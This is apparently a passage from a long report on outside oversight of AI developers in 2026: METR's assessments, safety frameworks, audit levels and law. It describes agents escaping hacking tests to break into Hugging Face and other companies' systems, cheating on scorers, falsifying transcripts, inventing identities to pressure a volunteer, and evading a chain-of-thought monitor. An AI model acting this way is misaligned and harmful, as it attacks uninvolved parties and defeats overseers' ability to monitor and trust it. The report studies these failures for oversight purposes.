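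Most of the gain seems to come from AI helping people. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more of their ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though staff saw "signs of life". In February, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility of substantial acceleration without full automation.

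In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It seems hard to reconcile with a pace that has only doubled, but Cotra shows how both could be true. She treats a model's capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, g_C, then to double overall progress the growth in efficiency has to rise from its old rate, g_A, by a factor of

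2 + g_C / g_A

The factor is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. She then assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, labour must grow by the square of the desired factor, which gives a speed-up of 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as research accelerates, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times, close to what the staff reported.

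The agreement may be partly luck. If labour counted for two thirds of research output instead of half, the required speed-up before the last adjustment would be only about 3 to 5 times. Programmers have also badly misjudged their own productivity before. But the calculation shows that a modest change in the overall pace can require a very large change in how people work, and that staff could feel such a change long before it was obvious in the models.

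METR's figures apply to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely they track broader ability in real work. Anthropic's benchmarks were also increasingly saturated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) takes the central finding seriously despite these limits and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What the public could not check

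Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. METR could state its main findings freely but had to leave out key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore learn that METR saw no obvious bottleneck, but they can't examine the analysis behind that finding. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

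The extent of the redactions differed greatly between METR's publications:

| METR's publication | What METR worked from | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Internal models, their raw reasoning and company data | None important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| Review on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | None |
| Review on automated research, November | The private Risk Report and extensive company data | METR described all that were important to its conclusions |
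| Assessment of acceleration, November | Company data and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The number of redactions doesn't reliably show how open a company has been. The October review had none, but METR had also seen the least information when writing it. The November assessment had the most serious redactions because Anthropic had shown METR closely guarded data.

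Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up their research. This is plausible, since any competitor would value a working method for faster research. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't judge how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full version, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. The letter said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them, and he wants Congress to obtain the full version.

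METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because Anthropic, which has seen all the evidence, agrees with it. But this is weaker support than an independent check would be, because both parties drew on the same internal data, and an error in that data could have misled both.

METR also did not determine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The figure would have helped show whether the resources Anthropic devoted to safety were growing along with its pace of development. In the second round, in the autumn, METR saw far more of how Anthropic develops its models than it had in the first. However, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, although it had tested such models itself in the first round.

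### Whether monitoring improved between the rounds

METR's two rounds don't show whether the companies' monitoring improved, because METR published no second measurement to compare with the first. In the spring, it looked at monitoring in four companies. In the autumn, it spent most of its effort on the pace of research, and it reviewed Anthropic's written case on misalignment without testing the monitors.

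Preparing for outside scrutiny improved one of Anthropic's searches. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and had found three. While collecting material for METR in August, it discovered transcripts that the scan had missed, including a fourth case, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is only one example, but it suggests that companies notice some gaps in their searches only when they have to assemble records for someone else.

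METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, carried out a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The findings apply to the system as it stood on and before 21 July, four months after METR's first round ended. A dedicated search may uncover weaknesses that a broader assessment would miss, so the findings don't show that OpenAI's monitoring had got worse. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

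## What real incidents show about testing and monitoring

METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses at OpenAI. Earlier that July, OpenAI's agents had exposed other weaknesses unprompted when they broke out of a test and into another company's systems. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI had disclosed incidents of their own. All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, and nobody had staged the misbehaviour.

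OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI, the agents being tested escaped through unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they attacked real organisations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the exercises. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* reports that Irregular told Reuters the "exact same" fault had led a Meta model to hack another company. The Straits Times'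 *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, and Irregular again cited the same issue.

AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

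| Incident | Did earlier tests predict it? | Who noticed? | Time to detection | Could logs reconstruct it? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | They had shown cheating, but not a joint attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days until OpenAI linked the attack to its agents | Mostly, with gaps and some falsified entries | Wider monitoring, round-the-clock alerts, stricter isolation |
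| Anthropic, four incidents from January | Only milder forms | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 7 months | Actions yes, motives only partly | New tests, blocking monitors, rules for test suppliers |
| AISI, July | Not at this severity | AISI's general security monitoring | About 3 days | Actions yes, beliefs unclear | Limits on internet access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |
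| Meta, disclosed in August | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Meta promised a full retrospective |
| Google, May | Unclear | Irregular notified the developers | About 2 months | Enough to show how the model got in and when it stopped | Irregular changed its testing processes |

### Warnings from earlier tests

Capability tests had shown that models were becoming good at hacking, but tests of propensity (what models tend to do) gave a weaker warning. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating on 26 June, the same day that OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the package service. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the later attack. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release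 evaluations could have missed that model altogether.

Anthropic had reported milder recklessness in its system cards, but its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models took similar actions in about 30% of runs, though only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

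Impossible tasks were a common factor in these incidents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. AISI found that faulty instructions had made some of its own tasks look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. Checking that tasks can be solved is an easy precaution, but it would not prevent every incident, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

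### Alarms without a response

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in the package service and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the service in the same way, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

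The monitoring tools had worked at least in part, but the people who received the alerts did not understand them. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how significant the messages between agents were. Senator Josh Hawley called the company's failure to act more drastically "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, another alert went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. A day later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found they matched. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer later said staff had not realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure.

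That disclosure led to further discoveries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July. One victim's announcement therefore probably brought to light intrusions, some of them months old, involving three other developers. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

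AISI was much faster. Its security staff saw data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the misbehaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring. AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked, and the volunteer kept the malicious code out of the project.

Both developers have since checked whether newer monitors would have done better. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than research runs, which left a large gap in the extensive monitoring that METR praised in June. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most worrying,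 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real.

These tests use known cases, and a monitor that catches those may still miss new ones or raise too many false alarms. OpenAI's new response rules address the 27 June failure more directly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What the logs could show

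OpenAI's report and the one by Wijk and colleagues appeared on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from 7 July or later. The account of missed warnings in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

The records of the attack were good. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

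About 7% of the transcripts the investigators had contained false entries. The agents believed an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, not a person, but false entries could also fool a human auditor relying on the same transcripts.

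Wijk and colleagues also had far too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and often had to rely on Sol's conclusions. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have spotted one.

The two reports also disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks had no solution.

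Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents after further analysis, which shows that a complete log of what an agent did and wrote can leave its motive unclear. In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action in isolation, and they judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. Clearer signs that the system was real did not significantly change the model's behaviour, although an unambiguous statement that a host was real mostly stopped it. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

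### When the test itself is dangerous

To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off its filters, set very hard tasks and let it work for a long time. Each of these choices makes a breakout more likely, and testers have to contain the model before they know how capable it is. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models attacked off-limits infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it means a capability test can be the most dangerous setting in which a model runs.

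Fictional networks seemed safe for testing because nothing inside them was real, but a capable agent that finds a way out can harm real systems. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that had one. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. AISI requires evaluators to justify internet access, and Anthropic sets conditions that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without safeguards.

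Shared suppliers need particular attention because one fault at Irregular affected three developers. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents.

Poor containment also makes test results unreliable. Within hours of setting up their message board, OpenAI's agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that were supposed to prove success. When agents share their discoveries, their runs are no longer independent, so the usual error bars on their scores are too narrow. At AISI, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

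Stricter containment makes a test a poorer guide to what an attacker with internet access could achieve. Clearer instructions would keep the test more realistic, but they are a weak safeguard on their own. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to attack only the named targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

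### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the July attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish. Other incidents happened earlier. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January, and Google's intrusions took place in May. The incidents look like a sudden outbreak in the summer because that is when they were disclosed, but they began at least six months earlier.

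Known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. These incidents left traces on other people's systems, where outsiders could notice them. An agent that quietly weakened its own developer's code would leave no outside victim to notice. Companies may also leave incidents undisclosed. As Platformer points out, OpenAI was not required to publish as much as it did. METR's Frontier Risk Report faced the same limitation when it used incidents to judge agents' motives.

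Even counting incidents is difficult. AISI's case can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. The OECD's public incident monitor appears to list Meta's case twice. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records harm to property.

The number of reports depends on several things at once:

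reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose that a developer's agents complete 1 million runs in one year and 4 million in the next, and that its reports of misbehavior rise from 5 to 40. The rate of reports therefore doubles, from 5 to 10 per million runs. If the developer discloses everything it finds, either the agents misbehave twice as often or the developer catches twice as large a share of the misbehavior.

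Time to detection helps separate these two explanations. If half of the known incidents used to be found within a month and nearly all now are, better detection probably accounts for much of the rise. If the delays have not changed, worse conduct is more likely. The comparison should include only incidents found within a fixed window, such as 90 days, because a recent incident cannot yet have a long delay. Anthropic's January case took about seven months to surface, so an August count would have missed a July incident that took as long to find.

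Incident rates also depend on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's rate was one in 12. The nearly 2,000-fold difference is not a fair comparison of how agents behaved, because every AISI run had internet access and many of the tasks were harder than intended. A fairer rate would be based only on runs in which an agent had both a way out and a reason to use it. Most of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search offered no such opportunity, so dividing by that total would make almost any model look safe.

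Searching old and new records with the same detector removes much of the ambiguity about whether incidents are increasing or detection is improving. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, but with so few cases, its true catch rate could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level, and the people who designed the search already knew about those four. OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from the training runs that had produced the models in the Hugging Face attack and found that cheating had increased as training went on. If the same detector was used on the early and late transcripts, better detection can't explain that increase, although a change in how openly the models wrote about cheating could. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run searches of this kind on developers' training data to find out how often similar incidents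 happened before anyone noticed one.

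## Who audits AI companies, and on what terms

Independent researchers can search a developer's training data only if the developer lets them. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that companies took part in outside assessments voluntarily, usually under confidential, one-off contracts. A developer could heavily influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and how much of it became public. Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered outsiders better terms, but they still choose who gets access.

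### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A company's own risk staff do the first round of checking. They work from a safety framework, the policy in which the company sets out how it will identify, measure and reduce severe risks and decide whether to go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and each of the 780 scores is backed by quotations from the framework.

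A framework that scored full marks would state the most risk the company will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It would then pair each measure of risk with a measure of control. For a coding agent, the company might set a rule that an outsider could check, such as requiring its monitors to catch 99% of staged attacks once the agent completes half of a set of hacking tasks. If the monitors fell short, the company would stop development or deployment until they improved.

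None of the twelve frameworks came close. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
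| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

The low governance scores are the hardest to excuse, because companies could copy each other or older industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail a role like chief risk officer. In risk analysis, by contrast, even a company that copied everything the others do would score only 39%, perhaps because the methods it needs do not exist yet.

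The wording of the frameworks also makes them hard to enforce. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" to reserve discretion over major steps such as pausing development. Several judged their own risk relative to what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry loosen its standards. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without explaining why.

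These scores measure what companies have written down. A company may do more or less than its framework promises, and the criteria give more weight to whether a commitment exists than to how good it is. Campos, a co-author of the study, had also helped write the benchmark. A different rater might well change a company's score by several points, but would probably still find that outsiders can't tell from most of these documents whether a company has kept its commitments.

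Risk reports apply the framework to particular models, and they can rest on thin evidence too. In February, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so its case on automated research relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR. METR, an outside reviewer with no formal power over Anthropic, found that case inadequate and got the company to reconsider it. METR published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes discussed there.

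### How much time and staff outsiders have

Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The private organisations that work with Anthropic include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

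These are exceptions. Most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as any paying customer, and some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them. Even the favoured few often had little time:

| Evaluator | What it examined | Time and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Three days |
| AISI and Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | Less than a week |
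| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 before release | 10 business days |
| METR | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | One person for three weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | Two people for three weeks |
| METR | The pace of research at Anthropic | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks |
| METR | Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, with continuing access |

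The model tests are the shortest, probably because they have to be finished before a release. Studies of the company itself don't have that deadline and can take longer. The assessment of Anthropic's research pace took about 28 person-weeks. If the six METR staff now at Anthropic all work there full time, they will do that much work every five weeks.

Few organisations could supply six such people. METR lists 25 technical staff. If all twelve companies with frameworks gave access to separate teams of six, those teams would need 72 people, nearly three times as many. Money seems less of a constraint, because METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August. But new staff still need to learn the work and earn the trust of companies that worry about leaks.

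Outside scrutiny is also uneven. The same list shows eight reviews, model evaluations and monitoring exercises at single companies between January and early November 2026, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. Google and Meta joined the four-company assessment in the spring, but Cohere, which had the weakest framework, does not appear on the list. Because participation is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide may not be examined.

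### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of review, the frontier AI audit, in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information for both tasks. This definition excludes most of what evaluators do today, including benchmark tests run through a public interface.

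The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors look at the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models, because an accurate finding about one system can give a misleading picture of the company. An excellent audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the research model behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face. A company might also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without the filters the auditors had tested.

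How far anyone can rely on an audit depends on what the auditors had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
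| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, with their weights, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

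The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the last two dates assumed large investments starting soon.

At level 1, one small team can carry out the audit. After three weeks, the team might report that it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The team accepts most of the company's statements, and its conclusion goes out of date quickly.

In a level 2 audit, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They check that the model they examined is the one in use, and compare written policy with what staff do. They could then report that the company had followed its own release rules for a particular model, but they would still have to assume that the samples they saw were representative and that nobody was actively deceiving them. Independence rules are also stricter at this level. Auditors must wait before moving between audit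 and industry jobs, and they can't get most of their income from one client.

At level 3, auditors stay for years and may investigate anything that worries them. They watch major training runs and releases as they happen. Their funding must come from someone other than the audited company. A separate oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the auditors' work. Such an audit should expose most concealment if the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent.

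Level 4 is for cases where nobody trusts the company at all, such as a US-China agreement on AI safety. Several independently chosen teams check the same facts. Hardware proves which computations it has run, inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. Even then, a completely new method of evasion might succeed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 audits for the leading ones. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic went further, but it falls between levels 1 and 2 because METR did not get access to the unreleased models or an answer on how Anthropic divides its computing power. Brundage and colleagues had expected level 2 audits to be practicable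 by then.

Some of the people behind this scheme would benefit from it. Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could sell or supply such audits. Their paper does take the danger of bad auditing seriously. It cites Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals their auditors had failed to prevent, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after regulators had for years let Boeing certify much of its own work. It proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises financial auditors.

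### From secrecy to a right to publish

METR's terms of access have changed a lot since 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement that covered everything. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. METR later asked people not to call this work an audit.

By the autumn of 2025, METR was publishing reviews that drew on confidential evidence. To review Anthropic's first report on sabotage, METR read existing internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that depended on this material. It also acknowledged that a determined developer could have gamed the review.

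Some work remained almost entirely private. After a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some of the researcher's own colleagues could read even a redacted copy (METR, 2026). This secrecy limits outside criticism and weakens colleagues' ordinary checks on each other's work. METR has similar rules, with six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026). Developers have some reason to insist on such rules, because attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

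METR said its spring assessment of four companies had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. The companies could withhold confidential evidence or withdraw in secret, but Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* notes that they had no editorial control.

On 14 October, METR set out an approach to transparency that partly addresses this problem. A company may still redact non-public information, but METR can now disclose that the company has done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. For its assessment of Anthropic's research pace, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of that assessment know roughly what is missing, which is an improvement on a report that only appears complete. But METR said that much of the missing evidence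 had several plausible interpretations, so readers still depend heavily on its judgement.

A day later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access like that of an employee, along with company equipment and a place to work. The team can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

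Anthropic invites evaluators in because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information would help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

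OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on 12 September, after Anthropic had made the same promise. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with its four assessors on 16 November fall short of that. He still welcomes them, because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But he is concerned that OpenAI announced the agreements without mentioning Altman's promise, as if quietly replacing it with something weaker.

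### Can an invited guest be a check?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for embedded evaluators in September. He wants leading companies to slow down together, and each will need to know that the others are keeping their word. Evaluators inside every company would check that it follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

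In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't comparable to a bank regulator, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges writes that under the standards for accountants, having lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally count as a conflict of interest.

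METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. But it uses the free access they provide for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criteria, but its operational independence is harder to judge, since an evaluator of closed models can do very little without the goodwill of the companies that own them.

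METR publicly criticised Anthropic's case on automated research in May and again in November, which is some evidence that friendly relations with the company have not silenced it. But the November criticism gave Anthropic no immediate reason to stop anything, because METR agreed that the current risk was low. The real test would be a finding that ought to delay an important model, and no such case is public. A company facing one would have the strongest motive to redact the evidence or end the arrangement. Because Anthropic announced this arrangement publicly, it would at least be harder to end quietly.

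Ajeya Cotra (2026), again writing for herself and not for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She points out that companies do not make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. An AI auditor often has to decide what the rules should be, whereas a financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with existing accounting rules.

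If Cotra is right, independence alone won't solve the problem. Even perfectly honest evaluators would be giving their personal judgement, and other researchers could not improve on it without seeing the evidence behind it. She therefore wants that evidence to be public. Embedding evaluators in a company mostly gives the evidence to a few trusted outsiders, which helps the public only as far as those outsiders are right. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

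### What the law requires

European law goes furthest. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. The version of the Code published in July 2025 also calls for independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could apply often.

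California relies more on disclosure. Its law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models they use internally. Developers must also say how far third parties took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require them to involve any. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, about the price of a level 2 audit.

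It remains unclear what would count as a violation. If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, it is very hard to show that it broke its promise, so companies may benefit legally from the vague language that lowered many scores in the study by Stelling and colleagues. Regulators could counter this by setting minimum contents for a framework, as the EU's Code does.

The laws also differ in the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU's Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover only information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms such as dependence on chatbots.

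At the US federal level, the commitment to outside auditing is a pledge by companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Many different arrangements could satisfy that wording. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, though he thinks they fall short of what Altman had promised.

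Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent work. Following a rule from finance, auditors would count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to give METR an adequate reason for dropping the question about computing power, or accept an adverse finding.

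## What experts expect to happen to oversight

Better access helps auditors only while AI systems leave evidence that people can read. In *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how long that is likely to last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis.

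AISI concluded that existing techniques largely work on today's systems and that developers could still gain from applying them more widely. But the techniques depend on features that current models happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text. Many of those features are likely to erode as developers train more capable models and give them more autonomy, and the techniques that might compensate are not yet mature.

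Taylor, the lead author, described present oversight as "Not great, not terrible" in his personal view. He wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad, for instance by reading the chain of thought or because the system admits it. The incidents that came to light that summer fit this description only loosely, since people did catch the agents, but in some cases months later.

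### More than twenty ways to lose sight of a model

Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty "degradation pathways", or ways in which oversight could get worse. The main ones threaten different kinds of evidence:

| Source of evidence | What it depends on now | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
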